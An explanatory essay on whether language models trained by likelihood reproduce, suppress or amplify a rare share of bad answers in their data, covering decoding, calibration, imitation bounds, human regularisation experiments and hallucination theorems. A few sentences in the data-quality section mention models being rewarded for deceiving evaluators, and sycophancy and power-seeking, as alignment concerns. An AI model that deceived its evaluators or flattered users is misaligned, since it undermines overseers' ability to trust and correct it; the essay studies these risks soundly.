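# Do generative models reproduce or suppress rare bad behaviour in their training data?

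## The question, with a dataset that is 1 percent bad

A generative model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, given some context, and produces outputs from those probabilities. The best-known kind is the large language model, such as GPT or Claude, which takes in text and continues it. At least in the first stage, developers train the model to imitate a large set of examples, mostly written by people, by adjusting it until it predicts them well. Some of the examples are bad, because people give wrong answers and dangerous advice and no filter catches all of it. Bad behaviour may then be about as common in the model's outputs as in its data, or less common, or more common, depending on how training went, how the model's operators sample from it, and where the bad examples occur in the data.

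Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 question-answer pairs. The answers are good in 99,000 pairs and bad in the other 1,000, and no label marks the bad ones. A bad answer might recommend a dangerous dose in reply to an ordinary question about headaches. Users then ask the model new questions from the same distribution as the training questions. What percentage of the model's answers will be bad?

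If the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, a bad-answer rate far from 1 percent must come from the training or from the way someone draws answers out of the model. Researchers usually distinguish tests on randomly held-out examples from tests on material unlike the training set. The forum essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that even this division is too coarse, because a great deal depends on how much and in what ways the new material differs from the old.

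A behaviour is a class of outputs that one would judge alike regardless of wording, such as those that give dangerous advice. Its training frequency is the share of training examples that show it, here 1 percent. A model matches that frequency if it gives bad answers about 1 percent of the time, suppresses the behaviour if it gives them clearly less often, and amplifies it if it gives them clearly more often.

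One intuition is that a generative model will match its training data, including the bad 1 percent, because an imitator copies everything. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) start from this intuition in *Transcendence*. Training only fits the model's outputs to the distribution of human ones, so one might assume that the model can at best equal the people it learned from. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training pushes a language model to predict human errors, and that it can do so without being prone to them. An actress who knows someone well can likewise play that person's mistakes without sharing the weakness behind them. If that is right, a more capable model might copy the 1 percent more faithfully.

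The rival intuition is that a learner picks up the usual pattern and drops the exceptions. If one person in a hundred answers a question badly, the most common answer is still the good one. Zhang and colleagues also defend a version of this, arguing that a model that learns from many people can act like a majority vote among them, which removes errors that differ from one person to the next.

These intuitions conflict less than they seem to. A reply under Yudkowsky's post points out that people use "GPT" for both a predictive model that outputs a set of probabilities and the techniques for drawing text from that model. The copying intuition is about the probabilities, while the washing-out intuition is mostly about the text. Another reply separates random errors from systematic ones. If the 1,000 bad answers are random slips, a model can learn little about them beyond how often they happen.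 If they all come from one popular myth about painkillers, it can learn the myth and which questions bring it out.

### How a model turns probabilities into answers

Language models work on tokens, the units that software splits text into. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word breaks into several. In an example vocabulary from *COMS 4705*, a Columbia University course on natural language processing, "undoubtedly" is a single token while "bestest" breaks into smaller pieces. The model chooses one token at a time, so a 50-token answer takes 50 choices in a row.

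For each choice, the model supplies a conditional distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability based on the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The word "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The distribution is called conditional because these probabilities would be different after a different opening.

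Training usually scores such predictions with cross-entropy. For each position in the training text, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the next word was "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it was "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. This is the same as making the dataset more probable, which is why it is called likelihood training. A model that gives a rare continuation too little probability incurs a large penalty whenever that continuation appears. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

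Producing text from a model's probabilities requires a rule for choosing tokens, and this step is called decoding. Sampling draws each token at random with the model's own probabilities, so in 100 tries the example continues with "all" about 44 times and with "that" about 8 times. Argmax decoding, or greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, which here is "all". Temperature is a setting, T, that moves between these two methods. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, in Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" drops to 0.02, and at T = 0.1 "all" has 0.95, which is close to argmax.

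As a simplification, suppose that every answer in the running example is a single token, either "good" or "bad", and that the model has learned the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 exactly. Sampling would then give one bad answer in a hundred on average, while argmax, which always picks the most likely token, would give none. The same model would therefore reproduce the bad behaviour or suppress it depending on which setting its operator chose.

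In practice, operators rarely use pure greedy decoding or plain sampling. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy decoding produces generic and often repetitive text, while plain sampling has the opposite problem. The vocabulary contains many odd tokens, and although each is improbable, their combined probability is high enough to produce strange sentences fairly often.

### One wording, a behaviour, and the average

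Many improbable things can add up to something common. This also matters for whole answers, where it is easy to confuse the probability of a particular text with the probability of a kind of text.

The probability of an exact string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The product shrinks quickly as tokens are added, so nearly every complete answer is improbable, whether it is good or bad. For example, a 50-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9 has a probability of about 0.005.

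The probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that count as that behaviour. If the bad answer to a question has 1,000 wordings, each with a probability of 0.001 percent, the model gives a bad answer 1 percent of the time. Someone who checked only one wording would find a probability of one in 100,000 and might wrongly conclude that the model had dropped the behaviour. The most probable string can also be bad when most answers are good. If the good answers are spread evenly over 10,000 wordings, each has a probability of just under 0.01 percent, while a bad answer that always takes the form of one stock sentence can have a probability of 1 percent. Argmax decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it may not produce that sentence. Even so, a model's most likely output can differ from what it does most of the time, and arguments about suppression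 often confuse the two.

Claims that models beat their teachers are usually about average quality. Zhang and colleagues give each pair of input and output a reward, which measures how good the output is, and rate a model by its expected reward over the test inputs. This measure does not count bad answers separately. Suppose the good answers in the dataset score 0.8 on average and the bad 1 percent score 0, so the dataset's average is 0.792. A model that gives bad answers 2 percent of the time, but whose other answers score 0.9, averages 0.882. It scores higher than its data even though it has doubled the rate of the behaviour that the developer worried about.

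The ranking depends on the score we give a bad answer. If a bad answer scores −10 instead of 0, the dataset averages 0.692 and the model 0.682, so the dataset ranks higher. The larger penalty seems more accurate for dangerous advice, though any particular figure is a judgement. Either way, we can't infer how often a model gives rare bad answers from the fact that it outperforms the people it learned from.

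### Bad answers and bad authors

The 1 percent figure also doesn't show who wrote the bad answers. Researchers call the people or systems whose actions make up training data demonstrators, or often experts. If 1,000 demonstrators write 100 answers each, 1 percent is 1,000 bad answers. Each demonstrator might have written one of them, or ten demonstrators might have written only bad answers and the other 990 none.

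Zhang and colleagues' formula for the data shows when this makes no difference. They assume that each input goes to one of k demonstrators at random, so that the probability of output y for input x is the plain average of the demonstrators' own probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

If all 1,000 authors answer every question badly at the same 1 percent rate, the average rate is 1,000 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.01. If ten authors always answer badly and the other 990 never do, the average is (10 × 1 + 990 × 0) / 1,000, which is also 0.01. A model given only the question therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

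Often, though, a model sees more than the question. A signature, a spelling habit or the name of a website may reveal the author. The relevant number is then the conditional frequency, the share of bad answers among training examples with that kind of context. If every author writes bad answers equally often, the conditional frequency is 1 percent whoever the author is. If ten people wrote all the bad answers, it is 100 percent in contexts that clearly point to one of them and zero in contexts that point to anyone else. A model that matches these frequencies perfectly could then be reliably bad in one conversation and harmless in the next.

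The standard for success also differs between the two versions. Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0, and a model never answers badly. If every author gives a bad answer 1 percent of the time, each averages 0.99 and the model beats them all. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, meaning a higher average reward than that of the best demonstrator. If ten authors give all the bad answers, the other 990 already have a perfect score and the model can only tie with them. The model suppresses the bad behaviour completely in both cases, but it transcends its demonstrators only in the first.

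### How clean the data would have to be

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and a 1 percent rate may be far too high for that purpose. Owain Evans studies how language models generalise from their training. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, he counts the helpfulness of current chatbots as a success for existing methods, but expects that systems making higher-stakes decisions will need to be much more reliable. Cleaning the data is an obvious remedy.

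People on alignment forums disagree about how clean training data must be. Some argue that a model that must never produce bad output needs training examples that are 100 percent clean, and they suggest, for instance, having a committee of models filter candidate examples before training. Their opponents reply that nobody can get perfectly clean data. At 99.999 percent clean, the running example would have one bad pair instead of 1,000, but they argue that even this should not be enough if the training process can learn from rare examples. Developers want that ability because much useful knowledge is rare, and a process that can learn an obscure fact from one document can presumably learn something bad from one document too.

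The argument has force, but it treats two kinds of rarity as one. A question about an obscure disease may occur only once in the 100,000 pairs, so its answer is rare but is also the only one the dataset has for that question. Now suppose that 500 pairs are about headaches and five of those have bad answers. Good answers outnumber the bad ones 99 to 1 in much the same context. A model under argmax decoding could reproduce the fact about the disease but not the bad advice about headaches, so a model that can learn from rare examples won't necessarily repeat every rare mistake. The worry is much harder to dismiss when the bad answer is about the obscure disease, because the dataset has no good answers in similar contexts.

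Those who favour cleaning also argue that a system could do without rare examples if it declined to act whenever its confidence was low. This would reduce performance somewhat, but cars also carry the extra weight of airbags for safety. Critics doubt that AI companies would accept the reduced performance. They also think that deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power-seeking do not come purely from the data, in which case removing bad examples one by one would not reliably remove the behaviour.

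In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, Hilton (2022) argues that outer alignment, the condition that the training objective favours aligned behaviour over unaligned behaviour, can be framed as a problem of data quality. Researchers mostly worry about errors caused by tasks that are too hard for humans to evaluate. Hilton agrees that these are especially bad, because they reward models for deceiving evaluators and get worse as models improve. But he thinks that mundane errors could also lead to catastrophe, and that preventing them depends on the quantity of data. People can scrutinise every item in a small dataset, but with a large one they have to delegate, check quality and guard against contributors who insert errors on purpose. At five minutes a pair, reading the running example's 100,000 pairs would take one person over 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time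 work.

Commenters on the post objected that a dataset does not determine how a model generalises, because many policies can fit it equally well. Hilton replied that he was discussing outer alignment and did not mean to play down robustness. The objection is much weaker when new questions come from the same distribution as the old ones, but it still partly applies because a finite dataset never covers every question.

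Hilton also raises the possibility that data quality matters greatly only in the last few rounds of fine-tuning. After a commercial language model has learned to imitate a large corpus, developers train it to follow instructions and to prefer some answers over others. This post-training can substantially change the rate of a behaviour. For example, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, on tests unlike the training data, further reinforcement learning outweighed the effect of earlier training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI.

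## Why likelihood training copies frequencies

The argument for frequency matching, which is about models before any post-training, has four premises:

1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.
2. The model has enough capacity and enough data to reach that lowest point, or to come close.
3. The operator samples at temperature 1.
4. Users' questions resemble the training questions.

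If all four hold, a model trained on the running example gives bad answers about 1 percent of the time. The first is a mathematical fact, but the other three depend on the model and on how people use it.

### Where the loss is lowest

Suppose again that an answer is just "good" or "bad". Let p be the share of bad answers in the data and q the probability that the model gives to "bad". Each bad example costs the model −ln q and each good one costs −ln(1 − q), so the average penalty is

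L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the minimum is at q = p. With p = 0.01, the minimum penalty is about 0.056 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with about 0.059 at q = 0.02 and about 0.058 at q = 0.005.

Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Squared error is also proper, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, so the copying does not depend on the logarithm.

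Real answers have many wordings, but the same reasoning works for whole strings. Let P(y) be the probability of answer y in the data and Q(y) its probability under the model. The average penalty then splits into two parts. One is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all answers y of P(y) × ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

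KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is therefore the model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the minimum possible. If the excess is zero, the model assigns the right probability to every string, and therefore to any set of strings, including the set of bad answers.

This argument depends on developers training with a proper loss. Reinforcement learning instead favours high-scoring answers and does not reward matching the data's frequencies.

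### Getting close to the minimum

No real model reaches the global minimum, and a limited model's probabilities may differ from the frequencies in the data by enough to matter. The usual test is calibration. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 40 percent happen 40 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Błasiok and colleagues show that minimising a proper loss over a restricted family of models need not produce a calibrated model, even if the family contains one.

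Their example uses logistic regression to fit an S-shaped curve to two equally common classes. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class jumps from 0 to one half at −1 and from one half to 1 at 1. A smooth curve can't match those steps, so its probabilities are wrong at most points. By symmetry, its average probability for each class is still one half. A model can therefore match the overall frequency of each class while getting the conditional frequencies wrong.

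There is a reason to expect at least the overall rate to come out right without a perfect model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider what happens if we multiply the model's probability for every string in some set by a factor s and then renormalise. The size of the loss's slope at s = 1 equals the gap between the set's probability under the model and its probability in the data. They apply this to the set of strings that the model rates above a certain probability, but the algebra works for any set. For the bad answers, the loss changes by

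−p ln s + ln(1 − q + qs)

and the slope at s = 1 is q − p. If the model gives bad answers 0.2 percent of the time, the slope is −0.008, so making them slightly more probable would reduce the loss. Training may leave a model far from the global minimum and still get the bad rate right, provided that it has made this one improvement.

That improvement may not be easy, because a language model only outputs probabilities for the next token and so can't directly turn up the probability of all bad answers. Suppose the answer so far has a probability b of ending up bad, and adding a certain token would change this to b′. To scale up bad answers by a factor of s, the model has to multiply that token's probability by (1 − b′ + sb′) / (1 − b + sb). So at every step, including the first, it needs some estimate of how likely its answer is to end up bad.

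Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. They prove that a model is calibrated about its most probable class exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in that class would lower the loss. In the running example, the most probable class is "good", so a model that correctly assigns it 99 percent probability also correctly assigns 1 percent to "bad".

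Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training will find these adjustments if the model can easily predict, from the question alone, which class its answer will fall into. That seems plausible for a rude answer, but much less plausible for an answer that goes wrong in the last line of a long calculation, since they expect calibration to break down when a model has to reason its way to a result. They support the conjecture with proofs of weaker versions and some experiments.

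### Too little data

The amount of data matters separately from the model's capacity. If the people who wrote the running example's answers have a true error rate of 1 percent, the share of bad answers in 100,000 pairs will rarely fall outside 0.94 to 1.06 percent by chance. The share varies much more for narrower kinds of question. With 100 pairs about one rare drug, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the answers is bad.

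*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) discusses the simplest case of this. A model that learns only the probability of a yes-or-no outcome estimates it as the share of "yes" outcomes in its training data. If the dataset happens to contain no "yes", the estimate is zero, which matches the training frequency perfectly but not the frequency of the source.

Developers with small datasets may also train on the same examples many times, until the model has memorised them. The loss can then be very low on the training data but not on new questions, where it has to be low for the model to be calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated for this reason, since developers trained them to fit small datasets exactly. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, which makes the two losses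 nearly the same. Fine-tuning on a small set of question-answer pairs may be closer to how those image classifiers were trained.

A shortage of data can even produce bad behaviour that the dataset doesn't contain. Kalai and colleagues consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as people's birthdays, and assume that every statement in the training data is true. They show that a calibrated model should still give false answers at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect errors on at least about 20 percent of birthdays. The model can learn from the text that a birthday question usually gets a date for an answer, but it has too little evidence to determine the birthday of a person the text hardly mentions. It can therefore give false answers at a substantial rate even though the training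 data contains none. Frequency matching is a better guide to behaviours that a model can recognise from the text, such as insults, than to those that depend on facts it has not learned.

Long answers cause a further difficulty if the model isn't flexible enough to reproduce the data's distribution exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that next-token training can then pick a model whose error grows with the number of tokens in the answer, even when a good approximation exists. If some setting of the model would match the distribution exactly, training gets closer to it as the number of examples grows, however long the answers are. But this guarantee only covers average quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average score falls below the data's by no more than a certain distance between the two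 distributions. If that distance is 0.01, the rate of bad answers could still double from 1% to 2%.

### Sampling and the mix of questions

Sampling at temperature 1 draws each token with the model's own probabilities, so whole answers, including bad ones, appear at the rates the model has learned. Using another temperature or always picking the most likely token (argmax) changes these rates.

The similarity of test and training questions matters for two reasons. One is that the overall rate of bad answers depends on the mix of questions. Suppose questions about doses make up a fifth of the dataset and have bad answers 5 percent of the time, while all other answers are good. The overall rate is 1 percent. If the developer puts the model into an app for pharmacists who ask only about doses, the rate rises to 5 percent, even though the model matches every conditional frequency in the training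 data.

Some questions also have no close counterpart in training. Kalai and colleagues give the example of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in the training text and which some models may get wrong. Such questions hardly contribute to the loss on the training distribution, so that loss is almost no guide to how the model answers them. Its rate of bad answers to them depends on how it generalises, and could be higher or lower than 1 percent.

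### Why sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove a limit on imitation, which they call Proposition 1. Their learner has unlimited data and can choose any function at all, so it reaches the minimum of the loss, and its probabilities equal the average of the demonstrators' probabilities. The expected reward on a question is a sum in which each answer's reward is multiplied by its probability. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the rewards:

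R(model) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ the largest of the R(fᵢ)

When sampled at temperature 1, the model's expected performance is an average of its demonstrators' performance, so it can't exceed that of the best demonstrator. It can match the best only if all the demonstrators are equally good.

Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1 and a bad answer earns 0. If one demonstrator answers badly 0.5 percent of the time and another 1.5 percent, a model that copies their average frequency answers badly 1 percent of the time. Its average reward is 0.99, compared with 0.995 for the better demonstrator. If 10 demonstrators always answer badly and 990 never do, the model's average reward is again 0.99, which is lower than that of 99 percent of the demonstrators.

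The proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer any given question. It would still hold if some demonstrators answered more often than others, as long as their shares were the same for every question, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest value either. The proof would not apply if people chose the questions they are good at, because the model would then imitate different people on different questions. Zhang and colleagues accept that transcendence might be possible in that case and leave it to future work.

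Proposition 1 also relies on the idealised learner. Because every possible input has some probability in training, this learner matches the demonstrators' average on all of them, and the result holds for any mix of test questions. A real model could do better or worse than that average. For example, a model that learned the usual answers well but was too small to learn the scattered mistakes could in principle beat all its demonstrators at temperature 1.

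### How much mismatch a small excess loss allows

Suppose, more realistically, that training gets close to the minimum but not all the way. The excess loss then limits how wrong the bad rate can be. To see why, split the KL divergence over whole answers according to whether the answer is bad:

KL over answers = KL for the event "bad" + p × (KL among the bad answers) + (1 − p) × (KL among the good answers)

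None of these terms can be negative, so the KL divergence for the yes-or-no event is at most the total. It has a simple formula:

KL for the event "bad" = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The bound also holds when p and q are average rates over many questions, because KL divergence is convex.

With p = 0.01, an excess loss of 0.001 nats per answer confines q to between about 0.6 and 1.5 percent. At the lower end, for example, q = 0.006 would already require an excess of 0.0011. So a model that really came within a thousandth of a nat of the minimum would have to reproduce the bad behaviour at something like its training frequency. Here are the smallest excess losses for a wider range of rates:

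| Model's bad-answer rate | Smallest possible excess loss (nats per answer) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.071 |
| 2 percent | 0.003 |
| 1 percent | 0 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.014 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.036 |
| one in a million | 0.082 |
| one in a billion | 0.151 |
| zero | infinite |

The bound weakens quickly. Cutting the rate from 1 percent to one in a million, which nearly eliminates the behaviour, raises the average loss by only about 0.08 nats per answer. The loss on each bad example rises by 9.2 nats, but only one example in 100 is bad, so this adds 0.092 to the average. The loss on good examples falls slightly, which subtracts 0.010. An excess of 0.08 nats is also compatible with a bad rate of nearly 11 percent.

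For comparison, a 50-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9 has a total penalty of about 5.3 nats. Averaged over 50 tokens, the 0.08 nats is less than 0.002 nats per token, which would be easy to overlook in a report of average loss.

Chen and colleagues get the same figure from a general result about single answers. If a model underrates some answers by a factor of N or more, where N is greater than e (about 2.7), the total probability of those answers in the data is at most the KL divergence divided by ln(N/e). For 1 percent of the data to be underrated 10,000-fold, the divergence must be at least 0.01 × 8.21, or 0.082.

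Likelihood training can still drop a rare behaviour almost entirely, even though the penalty has no upper limit. The penalty is infinite only when the rate q is exactly zero, and it grows very slowly as q approaches zero. It grows with the logarithm of 1/q multiplied by p, which is 0.01, so each further tenfold cut in q adds about 0.023 nats. For a behaviour with a training frequency of one in 10,000, each cut would add a hundredth of that.

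The penalty is even milder for behaviour that the data lacks. If no answer in the dataset were bad and the model gave bad answers 1 percent of the time, the excess loss would be only 0.01 nats. The reverse divergence, from the model to the data, would be infinite, but ordinary likelihood training does not guard against this. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) bounds the reverse divergence for a cautious imitator that underestimates the probability of each action and defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. This imitator should not do anything the demonstrator never would, though it may miss some of the demonstrator's behaviour. The result assumes that the candidates the imitator considers include the true demonstrator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where a finite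 divergence from a trained policy to its base policy means that anything impossible under the base policy remains impossible.

Developers usually can't check whether a model is within 0.001 nats of the minimum. They can measure its cross-entropy on new examples, but to find the excess they would have to subtract the entropy of the data, which is known only if the data came from another model whose probabilities are available. The standard is also strict for long answers. Over 1,000 tokens, it allows an average excess of a millionth of a nat per token. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the divergence over whole answers grew in proportion to their length. They also found that the share of answers to which the model gave far too little probability sometimes rose during training, even as the divergence kept falling.

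So a low average loss is poor evidence that a model has matched a rare behaviour. The better reason to expect a match is the slope of the loss, which Kalai and colleagues calculated. When a model has almost stopped giving the 1 percent of bad answers, the slope is small but consistent, at about −0.01, the same size as when it gives bad answers 2 percent of the time. Over the 100,000 pairs, the 0.08 nats adds up to about 8,200 nats. A model that can predict whether its answer will turn out bad should be able to remove most of that loss, given enough training. If it can't, or if training stops early, its rate of bad answers could remain well below 1 percent even though its average loss looks excellent.

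## How closely trained models match the frequency of rare things

Likelihood training penalises a model only slightly for getting a rare behaviour's frequency wrong, so theory alone can't predict how often a trained model will show the behaviour. Experiments can measure this if researchers define what counts as a match to its frequency in the training data. Psychologists already have such definitions because they study the same question in people.

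Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, tested 512 adults. Some watched ten marbles of two colours being drawn from a container, for instance nine blue and one orange, and then showed what another ten draws might look like. Others saw an object named ten times using two made-up words, and then named it ten times themselves. In the harder versions, participants tracked six containers or six objects at once.

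A participant who is probability matching makes choices that look like random draws from the ratio they saw. After seeing nine blue marbles and one orange, they will often produce nine to one again, but could easily produce eight to two or ten to zero by chance. Regularisers produce significantly less variation than random draws, and variabilisers produce significantly more. Ferdinand and colleagues measure variation by entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the options. With two options, entropy is 1 bit for an even split, 0.47 bits for nine to one, and zero if every choice is the same.

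People with a single container to follow matched its ratio on average. Those with six containers removed 26 percent of the variation, and those with six objects to name removed 53 percent. Of the 64 participants in the six-object version, 42 reduced the variation, 14 matched it and 8 increased it.

The participants also estimated the underlying ratios with a slider, and these estimates were no more regular than the data. They seem to have learned the frequencies without any bias towards regularity and lost the variation only when they produced their own answers. A language model's output can lose variation in a similar way if its probabilities match the data but its operator uses a decoding method that drops the less common answers.

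We can also use entropy to compare a model with its training data, which in the running example have an entropy of 0.08 bits. A model that never answers badly has an entropy of zero, so it regularises, while one that answers badly 5 percent of the time has 0.29 bits, so it variabilises. But a model that answers badly 99 percent of the time also has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so we still need to count the bad answers. Human participants favoured the rarer option in 150 of the 570 cases in which they reduced the variation, so regularising often suppresses a minority but can also amplify it.

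An earlier experiment by Hudson Kam and Newport, summarised by Ferdinand and colleagues, suggests that people suppress alternatives more strongly when the same combined share is split among more of them. Adults learned an artificial language in which each noun appeared with its main determiner (a word like "the") 60 percent of the time. When two other determiners shared the remaining 40 percent, the learners used the main one about 70 percent of the time. When 16 others shared it, they used the main one nearly 90 percent of the time. A model that matched frequencies exactly and sampled at temperature 1 would use the main one 60 percent of the time in both cases.

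### Rare sentences in an artificial language

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, which makes it hard to check a model's estimate. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by building an artificial language. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated whatever it generated as the language. They could then calculate the true probability of any sentence in the language from this first model.

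They then drew 1 million sequences, mostly single sentences, from the language and trained new models on them. Some of these models were also versions of GPT-2, and one was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. To test the models, they drew another 500,000 sequences and calculated the error on each one as the logarithm of the model's estimated probability minus the logarithm of the true probability. An error of −0.69, for example, means that the model gave the sequence half its true probability.

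The models underestimated the probabilities of most test sequences, and the error was larger for rarer ones, even though the models were able to represent rare sequences. After about five passes through the training data, one GPT-2 model had almost exactly the right probabilities for the sequences it had trained on, whether common or rare, but it still underestimated those of new ones.

LeBrun and colleagues trained models on 30 million sequences, in 60 rounds that each used a fresh batch of 500,000. With more training data, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off above zero.

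A model's probabilities must add up to one, so if it underestimates some strings, it must overestimate others. The researchers looked for the overestimated strings by making up to 30 random edits to each test sequence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. After enough edits, the model gave the resulting strings too much probability. It had therefore moved probability from unusual but well-formed sentences to ill-formed ones, rather than to the most common sentences. In the psychologists' terms, this is closer to variabilising than to regularising, and LeBrun and colleagues conclude that such models tend to spread probability too evenly over the possible strings.

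Some underestimation was inevitable, because the average error over sentences drawn from the language equals minus the KL divergence and is therefore negative for any imperfect model. The more informative finding is that the error grows as sentences get rarer. Length may explain part of this, because longer sentences are usually less probable and give the model more tokens to get wrong.

The experiment is also old for this field. The models were tiny compared with current ones, and 30 million sentences is a small fraction of what developers now use. But the GPT-2 learners had an easier task than models of real language do, because a model of the same kind generated the language they learned.

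### From rare sentences to rare behaviours

A model that underestimates improbable strings may not underestimate the rare bad answers in the running example, because a rare behaviour can consist of fairly probable strings. This is the case in the earlier example, where the bad answer is always one stock sentence. LeBrun and colleagues print three sample sequences with log probabilities of about −17, −29 and −41, so the most probable is nearly 30 billion times as probable as the least. The ratio of good to bad answers in the running example is only 99 to 1, a difference of 4.6 in log probability. Length and wording therefore affect a string's probability far more than whether it is good or bad.

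Even if the model underestimates every bad answer in the dataset, the overall rate of bad answers also depends on where the missing probability goes. Suppose that the model gives every well-formed answer, good or bad, 20 percent too little probability. Well-formed bad answers then have a total probability of 0.8 percent, well-formed good answers have 79.2 percent, and the remaining 20 percent goes to garbled text. The rate of bad answers depends on how much of the garbled text still conveys dangerous advice:

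| Share of garbled answers that are bad | Overall rate of bad answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 percent |
| 1 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.8 percent |

The same underestimates could occur whether the rate is below, at or above the training frequency. To find out which, a researcher has to sample answers and judge them, or group strings by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues do.

### A minority class of verbs

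A more direct test would vary how common a behaviour is in the training data and count how often the trained model shows it. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) comes close to this with Spanish verbs. *Poner* (to put) has an irregular stem in *pongo* (I put) and in all its subjunctive forms, such as *ponga*, but not in *pones* (you put). About 7 percent of Spanish verbs follow this pattern.

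The researchers built training sets in which 10, 50 or 90 percent of the verbs were irregular in this way. For each training set, they trained 12 models of each of five small transformer designs (transformers are the type of network behind current language models). Given two forms of a verb that was not in the training set, the model had to produce a third.

| Share of irregular verbs in training | Accuracy on irregular verbs | Accuracy on other verbs |
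|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 to 58 percent | 58 to 72 percent |
| 90 percent | 88 to 90 percent | 24 to 29 percent |

The models did worse on whichever class was rare, even when it was the regular one. This doesn't necessarily mean they learned to suppress the minority, because accuracy is a different measure from frequency. Two forms of an unfamiliar verb that both have the ordinary stem don't show whether the verb also has an irregular one. A model might then correctly estimate a 10 percent chance of an irregular form. But Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues decoded with beam search, which looks for the most probable output overall, so the model would nearly always produce the ordinary stem. Its accuracy on such irregular verbs could be close to zero even if its probabilities matched the data perfectly.

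Model design also made a large difference. When 10 percent of the training verbs were irregular, one design got 10 percent of the irregular forms right and another got 58 percent, with the same decoding. The better designs treated grammatical labels such as "singular" and "subjunctive" as an unordered set, while the worse ones gave them positions in a sequence. How well a model learns a minority pattern therefore depends on the model's design as well as the pattern's share of the data.

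### False statements from true data

A model can also produce bad outputs when its training data contain none, as Kalai and colleagues showed with people's birthdays. Their result extends a theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), where hallucinating means producing plausible but false statements.

Like the later result, the theorem concerns arbitrary facts. One of the paper's examples is a post saying that a certain person had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million true statements of this kind, 200,000 of which appear exactly once. A statement picked at random from the dataset has a 20 percent chance of appearing nowhere else in it, so the next statement from the same source has about a 20 percent chance of being new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

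A calibrated model has to reserve 20 percent of its probability for statements it hasn't seen, because new statements will make up 20 percent of what the source produces. But it can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones. For every true statement about someone's lunch there are a huge number of equally plausible false ones, so the model has to spread the 20 percent over all of them, and nearly all of it goes to falsehoods.

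Kalai and Vempala prove the following bound, which holds with at least 99 percent probability for n training documents:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements / number of false ones) − 7/√n

In the example, a perfectly calibrated model would produce false statements at least 19 percent of the time if there were a million plausible falsehoods for every truth. The bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, although Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker bounds that relax this assumption. The bound does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, and it gives little reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times. For example, most published articles appear in several places online, so Kalai and Vempala think invented references must have another cause, such as a model too small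 to store every article's details.

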